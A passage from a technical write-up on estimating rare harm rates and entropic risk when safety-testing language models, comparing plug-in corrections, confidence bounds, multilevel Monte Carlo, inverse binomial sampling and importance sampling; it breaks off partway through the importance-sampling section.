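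| Method | No harmful response | One | Two | Average over tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0 | 3.14 | 3.81 | 0.30 |
| Second-order correction | 0 | 3.59 | 4.05 | 0.34 |
| Bootstrap correction | 0 | 4.07 | 4.32 | 0.39 |
| Jackknife | 0 | 5.31 | 4.17 | 0.50 |
| Second-order jackknife | 0 | 7.0 | 2.5 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out cross-validation | 0 | 24.2 | 4.7 | 2.21 |

The first column applies to 90.5% of tests. Each method measures how much the estimate varies when some responses are left out or drawn twice. If all 1,000 losses are zero, every new sample also contains only zeros, so the estimate doesn't vary. The corrections can therefore raise the average only by raising estimates that are already too high.

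If a tester reported a positive number, such as 1, for every clean sample, the tester's assumptions would determine the size of that number.

Fitting a distribution doesn't solve this problem when the losses are only 0 or 1. If every observed loss is zero, both special fits put all their weight at zero, so there is no correction. If the fitted distribution were the true one, the median correction would be 1.164 and nine tests in ten would give exactly the right answer, but the tester would then have known the answer before drawing any responses.

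A tail fit uses more information when harm scores are graded, because mild harms can suggest how common severe ones are. But the fit assumes that severe harms continue the pattern of the mild ones. Suppose λL is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ordinary responses, but one response in 10,000 has λL = 10 for an unrelated reason, such as a memorised recipe for a poison. The true log μ is 1.35. Nine samples in ten contain only ordinary responses, and a perfect fit to those gives an estimate of 0.50. Under the fitted curve, a value of 10 or more has a probability of less than one in 10²², although one response in 10,000 has such a value.

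### An upper confidence bound

Instead of estimating log μ, the tester can report an upper limit that log μ probably doesn't exceed. If the harm probability is p, the chance of seeing no harm in 1,000 independent responses is (1 − p)^1000. This equals 5% when p is 0.00299, or roughly 3 divided by the number of responses. Any larger p would produce a sample with no harm less than 5% of the time, so 0.00299 is a 95% upper confidence bound on p.

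In the running example, log μ = log(1 + 22,025p), which increases with p. So p lies below its bound of 0.00299 exactly when log μ lies below log(1 + 22,025 × 0.00299), the limit of 4.20 given earlier. Jensen's inequality doesn't weaken the guarantee because it affects averages, and a confidence bound depends only on the order of values, which the logarithm preserves.

If the sample contains harmful responses, the bound on p is the value at which a count that low or lower has a 5% chance. With one harmful response in 1,000, the bound on p is 0.0047 and the bound on log μ is 4.66. With two, they are 0.0063 and 4.94. Unlike some of the corrected estimates, the bound always rises when the sample contains more harmful responses.

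However, the bound can't rank two models that both give 1,000 clean responses. A tester needs 29,956 clean responses to show with 95% confidence that log μ is below 1.164, the value in the example.

The bound also depends on the maximum possible loss. If the worst unseen harm had λL = 20 instead of 10, the bound on log μ after 1,000 clean responses would be 14.2. No sample can supply this maximum, but the scoring scale often does. For graded scores, the tester can choose a threshold before the test and treat every loss above it as the maximum. With λ = 10, a maximum loss of 1 and a threshold of 0.1, the bound is 4.23 if no response exceeds the threshold, only slightly more than in the yes-or-no case.

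Testing many prompts separately requires a higher confidence level for each bound if all the bounds are to hold. With 313 prompts, as in the tests by Angell and colleagues, about 16 of the 95% bounds could fail by chance. To be 95% confident that all 313 hold, the tester can allow each a failure chance of 0.05/313. After 1,000 clean responses to a prompt, the bound on its harm probability is 0.0087, and the bound on log μ rises from 4.20 to 5.26.

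## Removing the bias by randomising the number of samples

No estimator that uses a fixed number of responses can be unbiased, because its average is a polynomial in the harm probability and the logarithm is not a polynomial. This argument doesn't apply if the number of responses is random. Such estimators can be unbiased, but their variance is larger, and enormous for rare harms.

### A sum of differences, stopped at random

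Let S_k be the average value of log W̄ when the sample contains 2^k responses. In the running example S_0, the value for one response, is 0.001. S_10, for 1,024 responses, is 0.306, and S_13, for 8,192 responses, is 0.859. The limit is the true log μ, 1.164. A limit equals the first value plus all the later steps, so

log μ = S_0 + (S_1 − S_0) + (S_2 − S_1) + …

The tester can't estimate infinitely many differences, but can estimate their sum without bias:

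1. Estimate S_0 from one response.
2. Before each further difference, decide at random whether to continue.
3. Divide each difference by the probability of getting that far.

If the tester reaches a difference in one run out of eight, it is multiplied by eight in that run and contributes nothing in the others, so its average contribution is correct. This method is called Russian roulette. *SUMO* (Luo, Beatson and colleagues, 2020) traces it to unpublished work by John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, who used it to invert matrices. In another version, the tester draws a number N with probability p(N), estimates only the Nth difference, and divides it by p(N).

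Chang-han Rhee and Peter Glynn (2012), in *A new approach to unbiased estimation for SDE's*, developed the idea for random processes in continuous time, which a computer can only simulate in small steps. Successive terms of their series use finer time steps instead of larger samples. The estimate is unbiased, and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the computation, as in ordinary Monte Carlo. In 2015 they published the best stopping probabilities, and in the same year Jose Blanchet and Glynn applied the method to functions of averages, such as log μ.

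The stopping rule doesn't change the average of the estimate, as long as every difference has some chance of being included and the series converges absolutely. But it has a large effect on the variance. If the tester usually stops early, the late differences get huge weights, which raises the variance, but if the tester rarely stops early, the computation takes too long.

### SUMO adds one sample at a time

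Luo and colleagues developed SUMO (Stochastically Unbiased Marginalization Objective) to estimate log-likelihoods without bias in models with latent variables. SUMO starts from the K-sample lower bound and applies Russian roulette to the differences between estimates at successive values of K. Difference k is the logarithm of the mean of the first k + 1 weights minus the logarithm of the mean of the first k.

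One more sample changes a mean of k samples by an amount of order 1/k, so the average squared difference is of order 1/k². If R_k is the probability of reaching difference k, the variance depends on the sum of 1/(k²R_k), apart from small cross terms, and the expected number of samples depends on the sum of R_k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of these two sums is at least

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …)²,

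which is infinite. At least one of the sums must therefore be infinite, whatever the stopping rule. Luo and colleagues reach the same conclusion. The rule that their analysis suggests, R_k = 1/k, makes both infinite.

In practice they set the probability of reaching the kth term to 1/k only up to k = 80, after which it falls by 10% with each further term. The expected computation is then finite, at about five terms, but the variance is infinite because the weights grow exponentially while the squared differences shrink only like 1/k².

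SUMO nevertheless worked fairly well in training. Luo and colleagues compared it with the K-sample bound on images of handwritten digits, using the same average number of samples for both. The average negative log-likelihoods on test images were as follows (lower is better).

| Training objective | 5 samples | 15 samples | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-sample bound | 85.28 | 84.89 | 84.50 |
| SUMO | 85.09 | 84.71 | 84.40 |

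The jackknife version scored 84.75 with 50 samples, worse than the uncorrected bound. The gain from SUMO was smallest at 50 samples, probably because little bias was left to remove. Luo and colleagues had to limit very large gradients to get these results, and doing so puts some bias back. Very strict limits and no limits both gave worse models.

SUMO had a much clearer advantage when the aim was to lower a log-probability, because training can then lower the K-sample bound without lowering the true value. Luo and colleagues saw this when they fitted a model to a funnel-shaped distribution, a task that includes lowering the model's own log-probabilities. Training with the K-sample bound and few samples increased the bias until the estimates diverged to minus infinity, whereas training with SUMO was noisy but converged.

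### Comparing a sample with its two halves

Multilevel Monte Carlo doubles the sample at each step and estimates each difference in a way that cancels most of the noise. For difference n, the tester draws 2^(n+1) responses and divides them into two halves with means W̄_a and W̄_b. The mean of the whole sample is W̄ = (W̄_a + W̄_b)/2. The difference is

Δ_n = log W̄ − (log W̄_a + log W̄_b)/2.

Each half is an ordinary sample of 2^n responses, so the average of Δ_n is S_(n+1) − S_n, as the series requires. To see how quickly Δ_n shrinks, let d = (W̄_a − W̄_b)/2. Then:

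1. W̄_a × W̄_b = (W̄ + d)(W̄ − d) = W̄² − d².
2. Therefore Δ_n = −½ log(1 − d²/W̄²), which is about d²/(2μ²) in a large sample.
3. The variance of d is Var(W)/2^(n+1), so Δ_n is of order 1/2^n.
4. For large samples d is roughly normal, and the average of Δ_n² is about 3ρ²/(16 × 4^n), where ρ = Var(W)/μ² is the relative variance.

For example, if the two responses in the smallest sample have W = 1 and W = 9, then Δ_0 = log 5 − ½ log 9 = 0.51. If both halves have the same mean, the difference is zero.

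Averaging the logarithms of the two halves is essential. If the tester subtracted the logarithm of only one half, the difference would contain a term proportional to d, and the average square of the difference would shrink like 1/2^n instead of 1/4^n. By the same inequality as for SUMO, no stopping rule could then make both the variance and the expected computation finite.

With the two halves, many rules can. Blanchet, Glynn and Pei (2019), in *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo*, take one response and one randomly chosen difference:

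Z = log W₁ + Δ_N/p(N), with p(n) = r(1 − r)^n.

The variance and the expected number of responses are both finite for any r between 1/2 and 3/4. The variance is finite if the sum of E[Δ_n²]/p(n) is finite. The terms of this sum are proportional to 1/(4(1 − r))^n, so it is finite when r is below 3/4. The expected number of responses is the sum of 2^(n+1) p(n), whose terms are proportional to (2(1 − r))^n, so it is finite when r is above 1/2.

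Blanchet and colleagues choose within this range by minimising the product of the bounds on variance and computation. The best p(n) is then proportional to the square root of (1/4^n)/2^n, or 2^(−3n/2), which gives r = 1 − 2^(−3/2), about 0.65. A run needs 4.4 responses on average if the tester reuses the first response when computing the difference.

The number of responses in a run is extremely variable. Its variance is finite only if the sum of 4^n p(n) is finite, which requires r above 3/4, outside the permitted range. A non-geometric rule doesn't help, because the product of this sum and the sum of 1/(4^n p(n)) is always infinite. A tester can therefore have a finite variance for the estimate or for the amount of computation, but not both.

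### Conditions on the losses

The theorem of Blanchet and colleagues covers functions that grow no faster than a straight line and have a smooth enough slope near the true mean. If losses are never negative, W is at least 1 and the logarithm qualifies. The theorem also requires E[W⁶] to be finite. *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for intractable distributions* (2022) extends this work to samples from Markov chains and describes a trade-off in which smoother functions need fewer finite moments.

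Goda and Ishikawa (2019), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of log marginal likelihood*, give a condition for the logarithm under which the variance of the differences falls like 1/4^n, even if W can come close to zero. The condition is that |W/μ|^s and |log(W/μ)|^t have finite averages for some s > 4 and t > 2 with (s − 4)(t − 2) ≥ 8. For example, s = t = 6 is enough.

These conditions matter most for losses without an upper limit. Suppose the probability of a loss above x falls like exp(−θx). The entropic risk exists for every λ below θ, but W has a finite sixth moment only if λ is below θ/6. The theorem of Blanchet and colleagues therefore gives no guarantee for the cautious settings with λ between θ/6 and θ.

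Harm scores with a fixed maximum satisfy the conditions if losses are nonnegative. In the running example, however, E[W⁶] is about 10²², so the guarantee of a finite variance is of little practical use. The method can't estimate the logarithm of the harm probability itself, because W is then 0 for a harmless response, which makes S_0 minus infinity.

### What later work found

Without random stopping, multilevel Monte Carlo estimates a fixed number of differences, using many prompts for the early ones, which take little compute, and few for the late ones, which take more. Omitting the remaining differences leaves a small bias. *Efficient Debiased Variational Bayes by Multilevel Monte Carlo Methods* (Ishikawa and Goda, 2020) reports that estimating an average of logarithms with error ε takes order 1/ε³ samples with ordinary nested Monte Carlo and order 1/ε² with the multilevel method. Random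 stopping also removes the remaining bias.

Ishikawa and Goda measured the differences in a model of handwritten digits after 200 of the 1,200 training iterations it needed. At each level, the average difference halved and the variance fell to a quarter, as the theory predicts. But the pattern broke down as training continued, and they left the problem open. They also found that multilevel estimates took longer to compute than nested ones with the same number of samples, but were more accurate.

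Shi and Cornish (2021) proved in *On Multilevel Monte Carlo Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Deep Latent Variable Models* that multilevel gradient estimates have finite variance under reasonable conditions. With the same expected amount of computation, their estimates outperformed the K-sample bound and another debiasing method in several applications.

*Towards a turnkey approach to unbiased Monte Carlo estimation of smooth functions* (Chopin, Crucinio and Singh, 2024) examines the unpredictable amount of computation each estimate needs. In an image reconstruction experiment, the number of samples per estimate averaged 12 with a variance of 22,400 for the multilevel method, and 10 with a variance of 90 for the paper's own method. The final accuracy was similar.

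Their method replaces the sequence of growing samples with a Taylor series. For a chosen number x₀,

log μ = log x₀ + (μ/x₀ − 1) − (μ/x₀ − 1)²/2 + (μ/x₀ − 1)³/3 − …

The product of k independent copies of W/x₀ − 1 is an unbiased estimate of the kth power of E[W]/x₀ − 1. The tester stops the Taylor series for the logarithm at a random term, using the Russian roulette method. Reusing all the samples for every power reduces the variance.

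Chopin and colleagues show that the best x₀ is μ + Var(W)/μ. With this choice, their condition for finite variance requires the average number of samples to exceed the relative variance ρ. In the running example, that means an average of more than 4,730 responses per estimate. They met the same problem in a test model with 20 dimensions, which would have needed far more than 100 million samples per data point. With two and five dimensions, their estimates were more accurate than multilevel estimates.

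The tester also needs a pilot sample to choose x₀. If the pilot contains no harm, every W is 1 and the tester sets x₀ = 1. The series for log μ doesn't converge there, because μ/x₀ − 1 is 2.2. Their safeguard, which resamples the pilot to find a cautious x₀, also returns 1.

The best stopping probabilities for multilevel estimates also depend on unknown quantities, the average squares of the differences. In *Error analysis and optimal sample allocation for randomized unbiased estimation*, He and Zheng (2026) study how much efficiency is lost when these averages are estimated from a pilot. For a fixed number of differences, the expected loss falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the pilot. Cutting off the series adds another error. They found that distributing the pilot samples unevenly over the differences reduced the loss substantially. Their analysis assumes that every estimated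 square is positive, but if no harm occurs in the pilot, all of them are zero.

Removing bias doesn't always improve the result. *Bias-Free Scalable Gaussian Processes via Randomized Truncations* (Potapczynski, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied random stopping to two approximations used in fitting statistical models. Random stopping improved the fits for the first approximation, whose bias fell exponentially with computation, because it added little variance. The second approximation's bias fell slowly, and the extra variance made training slow. The rare-harm case resembles the second, because its bias also falls slowly at first.

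For quantities that involve a step function, such as the share of prompts whose harm probability exceeds a limit, the multilevel differences shrink slowly and occasionally take extreme values. The standard multilevel method then needs on the order of ε^(−2.5) samples. Xu and Wang smooth the step by averaging exactly over one of the outer random variables, which brings the computation close to order ε^(−2). This works for market scenarios, where a formula describes that variable, but a set of written prompts has no obvious variable of this kind.

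In *Unbiased Parameter Estimation for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, Chada, Jasra and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating log-likelihoods altogether. In their view, unbiased log-likelihoods take a lot of computation when an optimiser needs a new one at every step. They apply random stopping to the fitted parameters instead, and report faster computation.

### The one-in-10,000 case

Suppose the tester uses Z with r = 0.65 in the running example. If a run contains no harmful response, every logarithm is zero, so Z = 0. If it contains exactly one, Z depends on N.

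| N | Responses drawn | Probability of this N | Δ_N/p(N) with one harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 65% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.9% | 114 |
| 6 | 128 | 0.13% | 1,770 |
| 9 | 1,024 | 0.0056% | 21,900 |
| 12 | 8,192 | 0.00025% | 154,000 |

If the harmful response is the first one drawn, log W₁ adds another 10.

Only about one run in 2,300 gives a nonzero estimate. Those estimates average about 2,700, although log μ can't exceed 10. The average over all runs is exactly 1.164.

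A budget of about 1,000 responses allows the tester 227 runs. In about nine tests out of ten, every run returns zero, as does the plug-in estimate. The usual standard error is then also zero, so the tester has no warning.

Averaging more runs solves the problem only slowly. Almost three quarters of the average comes from runs with N of 10 or more, which draw at least 2,048 responses each and happen once in 32,768 runs. A tester who averages 10,000 runs will probably see none of these and will usually get an estimate that is too low.

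The standard deviation of a single run is about 550, so the tester needs about 31 million runs, or 136 million responses, to bring the standard error down to 0.1. Pooling all responses and taking one logarithm gives the same standard error with about 473,000 responses and a bias of only −0.005. The unbiased method therefore needs almost 300 times as many responses.

Any upper limit on the number of responses in a run brings the bias back, because it makes the average result a polynomial in the harm probability again. If the limit is 1,024 responses, the average result is S_10, or 0.306, the same as for a plug-in estimate from 1,024 responses. *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* (2024) includes a limited version that accepts a low bias.

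### When the exchange is worthwhile

The variance is much smaller if the series starts from a larger sample. If the first term is the logarithm of the mean of n₀ responses, and each difference uses n₀ times as many responses as before, the first term has a variance of about ρ/n₀. By the large-sample formula for Δ_n, the random correction adds a variance of about (ρ/n₀)², which is comparatively small when n₀ is well above ρ.

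In the running example, starting from 8,192 responses, with a separate sample for the first term, reduces the extra sampling from a factor of almost 300 to about 8. But a tester who knows enough to choose that starting size can expect to see harm in the first sample anyway, so for a single prompt it is simpler to pool the responses and accept the small remaining bias.

The method is more useful for figure B, the average of log μ(X) over many prompts. Adding prompts doesn't reduce the bias, but it does reduce the random error of an unbiased estimate, so the tester can do one short run per prompt and average the results.

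Suppose that for each prompt, W is c or 9c with equal probability, and that log c varies between prompts with variance 1. The relative variance within a prompt is then 0.64. With about 44,000 responses, the tester can run the unbiased method once on each of 10,000 prompts, with a typical error of 0.016. Under the earlier formula for dividing a budget, the best nested design uses about 2,100 prompts with 21 responses each and has a typical error of 0.027. With 100 times the budget, the typical error is 0.0016 for the unbiased method and 0.0058 for the nested design. The comparison counts only responses, which favours the unbiased method because it uses almost five times as many prompts even at the smaller budget.

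Unbiased runs are also easy to distribute over many computers, because each computer can work independently and the tester only has to average the results. *When are Unbiased Monte Carlo Estimators More Preferable than Biased Ones?* finds that the average completion time then stays bounded no matter how accurate the final estimate has to be. However, the slowest run can still take a very long time.

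These advantages depend on the relative variance being moderate for every prompt. If one prompt has a one-in-10,000 chance of harm with λL = 10, a short run on it will almost always return zero and very occasionally a number in the thousands. That number can outweigh all the other prompts in the average, but if the tester discards it as an outlier, the estimate is no longer unbiased.

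## Drawing until the first harm: inverse binomial sampling

Multilevel estimates vary so much because the tester decides when to stop without looking at the responses. In inverse binomial sampling, the tester instead stops at the first harmful response. The resulting estimate of log p, where p is the probability of harm, is still unbiased, and its variance stays below a small fixed limit however rare the harm is. With one extra step, the method also estimates log μ, as long as the loss has a known maximum.

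### The procedure and its proof

The tester draws responses to a prompt until the first harmful one, which comes at draw K. The estimate of log p is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or 0 if the very first response is harmful. If the first harm comes at the second draw, the estimate is −1. At the third draw it is −1.5, and at the 10,000th it is −9.79. The proof that these estimates average exactly log p is short:

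1. The sum contains the term 1/k only if the first k responses are all harmless.
2. For independent responses, the probability of this is (1 − p)^k.
3. The average estimate is therefore −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].
4. This is the Taylor series of log p around p = 1, which converges for every p above 0.

K has no upper limit, so the impossibility argument for fixed samples doesn't apply. Van Opheusden and colleagues take the proof from a 1959 paper by Morris de Groot. They add that no other function of K is unbiased, because a function has only one Taylor series.

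*Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (2026) uses similar sums to estimate how much better one option is than another when each comparison gives only a noisy yes or no. In the usual logistic model, this gap is proportional to log p − log(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first option wins. Each run repeats the comparison until the result differs from the initial result, and the sum depends on the number of comparisons made.

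### Cost and variance

A run takes 1/p draws on average, or 10,000 in the running example. The length varies a lot, and one run in twenty takes more than about 30,000 draws. The variance of the estimate is

(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/4 + (1 − p)³/9 + …,

which is never above π²/6, or 1.645, so the standard deviation is never above 1.283. If the harm becomes ten times rarer, runs become ten times longer, but this only shifts the estimates down by about log 10 and leaves their spread almost unchanged.

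A single run still gives only a rough estimate. When the true log p is −9.21, nine runs in ten give an estimate between −10.88 and −6.82, which correspond to harm probabilities of one in 53,000 and one in 900.

Van Opheusden and colleagues also estimate the variance from the run, as 1 + 1/4 + … + 1/(K − 1)². In their simulations, the resulting error bars were accurate for sums over many observations. They can mislead for a single prompt, because if the first response is harmful, both the estimate and its error bar are zero.

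No unbiased method that uses 1/p draws on average can have a standard deviation below √(1 − p). Inverse binomial sampling comes within 30% of this limit, but averaging many runs doesn't close the gap. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, nearly closes it by waiting for the rth hit instead of starting again after each one. If that hit comes at draw N, the estimate is

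−(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(N − 1)).

The estimator is unbiased, and its variance is below 1/(r − 1) for every p. With r = 101, the standard deviation is below 0.1. In the running example, this takes about 1.01 million responses on average, compared with 1.64 million for averaging separate runs.

Other stopping rules of this kind estimate p itself. *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2019) gives a number of hits that guarantees a chosen relative accuracy. For an estimate within 50% of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs 52 hits, however small p is. *An unbiased estimate for the mean of a {0,1} random variable* (2013) constructs an estimate whose relative error has the same known distribution for every p. The logarithm of this estimate therefore has the same bias for every p, which the tester could calculate and subtract.

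### Tests against fixed sampling

Van Opheusden and colleagues compared inverse binomial sampling with fixed sampling on three tasks from psychology. They simulated a participant's answers using known settings, then tried to recover those settings by maximising the estimated log-likelihood of the answers.

In the first task, the participant made 600 judgements about whether a pattern tilted left or right, and sometimes guessed at random. With fewer than 20 samples per judgement, fixed sampling gave strongly biased estimates of the participant's perceptual noise. Even 100 samples were barely enough to estimate the rate of guessing. With two or three runs per judgement, inverse binomial sampling was nearly as accurate as the exact likelihood. One run per judgement took only 2.2 samples on average, because most answers were easy to match and only the few surprising ones needed long runs.

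The results were similar in the second task, where the participant had to spot which of six patterns had changed. The third task was a board game for which no formula gives the likelihood. Fixed sampling underestimated the noise in the player's judgement of positions even with 100 samples per move, while inverse binomial sampling estimated it accurately with a quarter as many. Both methods gave biased estimates of the player's chance of overlooking a feature of the board, with similar errors.

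The events in these tests were all more common than the harm in the running example. In the first two tasks, random guessing kept the probability of every answer above roughly one in 600. Van Opheusden and colleagues also found that fixed sampling is slightly more efficient for a single probability once the sample is large enough to make its bias negligible.

Inverse binomial sampling has an advantage when many logarithms are added or averaged. In a sum over N prompts, bias grows in proportion to N and random error only to √N. Suppose each prompt has a harm probability of 0.0001 and both methods use 10,000 responses per prompt on average. Fixed sampling with the repair for zero counts then overestimates log p by 0.57 on average, whatever the number of prompts. The typical errors of the average log p are as follows.

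| Prompts | Fixed sampling | Inverse binomial sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

A similar sum appears in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), which tries to detect whether a model's training data included a given text. The method estimates each word's probability by sampling continuations from the model, adds a small constant ε, takes the logarithm, and sums the logarithms over the text. A word that never appears in the samples contributes log ε, so the total for a text with many unusual words could depend heavily on ε. The method reduces this problem by smoothing the estimated probabilities. Inverse binomial sampling would remove the bias, but the unusual words would take very many samples to appear.

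### Extending the method to entropic risk

Entropic risk needs an extra step, which we derive here. Suppose the loss is between 0 and b, so that W = exp(λL) is at most B = exp(λb). The tester turns each W into a yes-or-no result and then proceeds as before:

1. Draw a response, compute W, and accept the response with probability W/B, using a random number.
2. Averaged over responses, the probability of acceptance is E[W]/B = μ/B.
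3. Continue until the first acceptance, at draw K. The sum −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(K − 1)) is then an unbiased estimate of log(μ/B).
4. Add log B, which is λb, to get an unbiased estimate of log μ.

The estimate can never exceed λb, so a single run can't produce a value in the thousands, as the multilevel method can. *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means* (2007) handles bounded variables without random acceptance by drawing samples until their sum passes a threshold. But it estimates the mean, and the logarithm of that estimate would generally be biased.

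In the running example, B is 22,026. The tester accepts every harmful response and accepts each harmless response with probability 1/22,026. The overall acceptance probability is 3.2025/22,026, or 0.000145, so a run takes about 6,900 responses on average. The estimate of log μ has a standard deviation of 1.28, which is larger than the true value of 1.164.

About one run in six gives a negative estimate, although log μ can't be negative when losses are never negative. Replacing these estimates with zero would make the average too high. Also, 31% of runs end with a harmless response that the tester accepted by chance.

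The method also needs a true upper limit b on the loss. If the tester sets b too high, the estimate is still unbiased, but the number of responses grows in proportion to B. If b is too low, some acceptance probabilities would have to exceed 1, and capping them at 1 makes the estimate too low on average. Even with the correct limit, high risk aversion can make the method impractical. When the maximum loss is 1, a run on a model that never causes harm takes e^λ responses on average, which is 22,026 for λ = 10 and 485 million for λ = 20.

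### Comparing budgets

The next table shows how many responses each method needs to estimate log μ with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the running example.

| Method | Responses | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pool all responses and take one logarithm | 473,000 | −0.005 |
| Wait for the 101st acceptance | 695,000 | 0 |
| Average about 164 runs, each to the first acceptance | 1.13 million | 0 |
| Multilevel estimate with random stopping | 136 million | 0 |

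With 1.13 million responses, the pooled estimate has a standard deviation of 0.065 and a bias of −0.002. Removing a bias this small isn't worth the extra random error. Part of that error comes from the random acceptance step, which replaces the exact value of W with a noisier yes-or-no result.

However, inverse binomial sampling needs less than a hundredth as many responses as the multilevel method. The total number of responses is also predictable, averaging 1.13 million for the 164 runs with a standard deviation of about 88,000. The estimate and the number of responses both have finite variance, which the multilevel method can't achieve.

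As with the multilevel method, unbiasedness is more valuable for figure B, the average of log μ(X) over prompts. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts, each with the harm probability of the running example. One run per prompt takes about 6.9 million responses in total and gives an unbiased average with a standard error of 0.04. Drawing the same number of responses for every prompt and averaging the plug-in estimates gives a standard error of 0.03 but a bias of −0.35. With ten times as many prompts, the unbiased method's standard error would fall to 0.013.

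The tester can reduce the random error further by giving some prompts more runs than others. For a fixed expected number of responses, van Opheusden and colleagues show that prompts with p near 1/2 should get the most runs. A prompt with a 1% harm probability should get about ten times as many runs as one with a 0.01% probability, because runs take more responses when harm is rarer. The best allocation depends on the unknown probabilities, so they recommend estimating these first and then fixing the number of runs for each prompt. The estimate remains unbiased as long as every prompt then gets at least one new run.

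### Stopping early

If a prompt's harm probability p is zero, a run to the first harmful response never ends. No finite estimate would be right in that case, because log p is minus infinity. When p is very small, the run ends but can be impractically long. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harm probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, for which a single run would take between 100,000 and a billion responses on average.

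Many prompts in a real test could be like this. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 responses from Olmo-3-7B to each of 313 harmful requests. For 82% of the requests, no response was harmful, so about 257 runs would still have been going. For one request to another model, Phi-4, they estimated a harm probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², which means a single run would take about 200 billion responses on average.

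The tester must therefore limit each run to T responses. If none of them is harmful, the tester reports −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T). With this limit, the average estimate contains only the first T terms of the series for log p, so it is too high. The effect in the running example is as follows:

| Limit T | Runs stopped without harm | Average responses per run | Bias in log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 100 | +4.03 |
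| 1,000 | 90.5% | 952 | +1.82 |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 6,321 | +0.22 |
| 30,000 | 5.0% | 9,502 | +0.01 |

This error makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is the safer direction. But with a limit of 1,000 draws, the estimate is always −7.49 for a harmless prompt and almost always −7.49 for a prompt with a harm probability of one in a billion. Leaving out the unfinished runs would be worse. At the same limit, the finished runs in the running example average −6.46, 2.75 above the true value.

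*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately uses the shortened series to train models on problems with checkable answers. Here p is the probability of a correct answer, and the ideal objective is the average of log p over problems. With T = 1, the series gives p − 1, so training maximises the ordinary success rate. More attempts per problem allow more terms, which bring the objective closer to the average of log p and give more weight to problems the model rarely solves.

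Van Opheusden and colleagues apply a limit to the whole data set. They draw one sample for every observation, then another for each observation they haven't yet matched, and so on. The estimated total log-likelihood can only fall as they continue, so they stop once it drops below the value for random guessing. This works well when fitting a model, because nobody needs a precise score for settings that fit badly. But in a safety test, a low log p means the prompt is safe, so such a limit would affect the estimates for the safest models.

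Their other solution is to have the simulated participant sometimes guess at random, so that every answer has a positive probability. The acceptance step for entropic risk has the same effect, because the tester accepts a harmless response with probability e^(−λb). Every run for log μ therefore ends eventually, even if the model never causes harm, and the estimates for such a model correctly average zero.

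Harmless prompts can still use up most of the budget. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts lead to harm in one response out of 100, and the others never do. With λ = 10, one run on each of the 10 dangerous prompts takes about 1,000 responses in total, whereas the runs on the 990 harmless prompts take about 22 million. The estimates for the harmless prompts are pure noise from the tester's random numbers, with a standard deviation of 1.28 each. A plug-in estimate gives exactly zero for each harmless prompt, and with only 1,000 responses per prompt, it biases figure B by −0.001. Inverse binomial sampling is therefore a good choice for figure B only if rare harm is spread over many prompts.

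Mistakes by the judge can also end runs too early. Angell and colleagues warn that language models used as judges are fallible. If the judge in the running example wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses, a run takes only about 909 draws on average to reach its first flagged response, and the average estimate of log p is −6.81 instead of −9.21. A person could check each flagged response and continue the run if it is harmless, which would mean reading an average of 11 flagged responses for each harmful one.

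## Making rare harms appear: importance sampling and tail extrapolation

The methods so far all draw responses from the model under test, so the tester has to wait for the harm to occur. In importance sampling, the tester draws from a different model, called the proposal, in which harm is common, and weights each response to correct for the change. A good proposal makes the harm appear in the sample and lowers the relative variance that causes the Jensen bias. In extrapolation, the tester instead infers the unseen part of a distribution from the measured part.

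### Sampling from one model to measure another

Let P(y) be the probability that the model under test gives response y, and Q(y) the probability under the proposal. The tester draws n responses from the proposal, multiplies each response's W by the weight P(y)/Q(y), averages the products and takes the logarithm. The average is an unbiased estimate of μ because Q cancels in the expectation, as it did in the weights for chains of thought. This requires Q(y) to be positive for every response the model under test can give. The logarithm is still too low on average, but the relative variance in the bias formula is now that of the weighted values.

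Suppose that half of the proposal's responses in the running example are harmful, and that the relative probabilities among the harmful responses, and among the harmless ones, are unchanged. A harmful response then has weight 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and a harmless one has weight 0.9999/0.5, or almost 2.

| | Original model | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful responses in 1,000 | 0.1 | 500 |
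| Weighted W of a harmful response | 22,026 | 4.41 |
| Weighted W of a harmless response | 1 | 2.00 |
| Relative variance | 4,730 | 0.14 |
| Bias of log μ | −0.862 | −0.00007 |
| Typical error of log μ | 1.27 | 0.012 |

With this proposal, 15 responses are enough for a standard error of 0.1, whereas pooling ordinary responses needs 473,000. The gain also applies to figure B, the average of log μ(X) over prompts. With 1,000 such prompts and 1,000 responses to each, its bias also falls from −0.862 to −0.00007.

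Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, show that the variance is smallest when Q(y) is proportional to P(y) times the size of the quantity being averaged. For μ, the best proposal therefore produces harm with probability 0.69. Every weighted value then equals μ, so a single response gives the exact answer. For the harm probability, the best proposal produces only harmful responses. Neither proposal can be used in practice, because computing its probabilities requires knowing the answer.

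### When the proposal misses part of the harm

Suppose the harm takes two forms, each with probability 0.00005 under the original model. The proposal produces the first form in half of its responses, but the second only once in a million. A response of the second form then has a weight of 50, and its weighted W is about 1.1 million.

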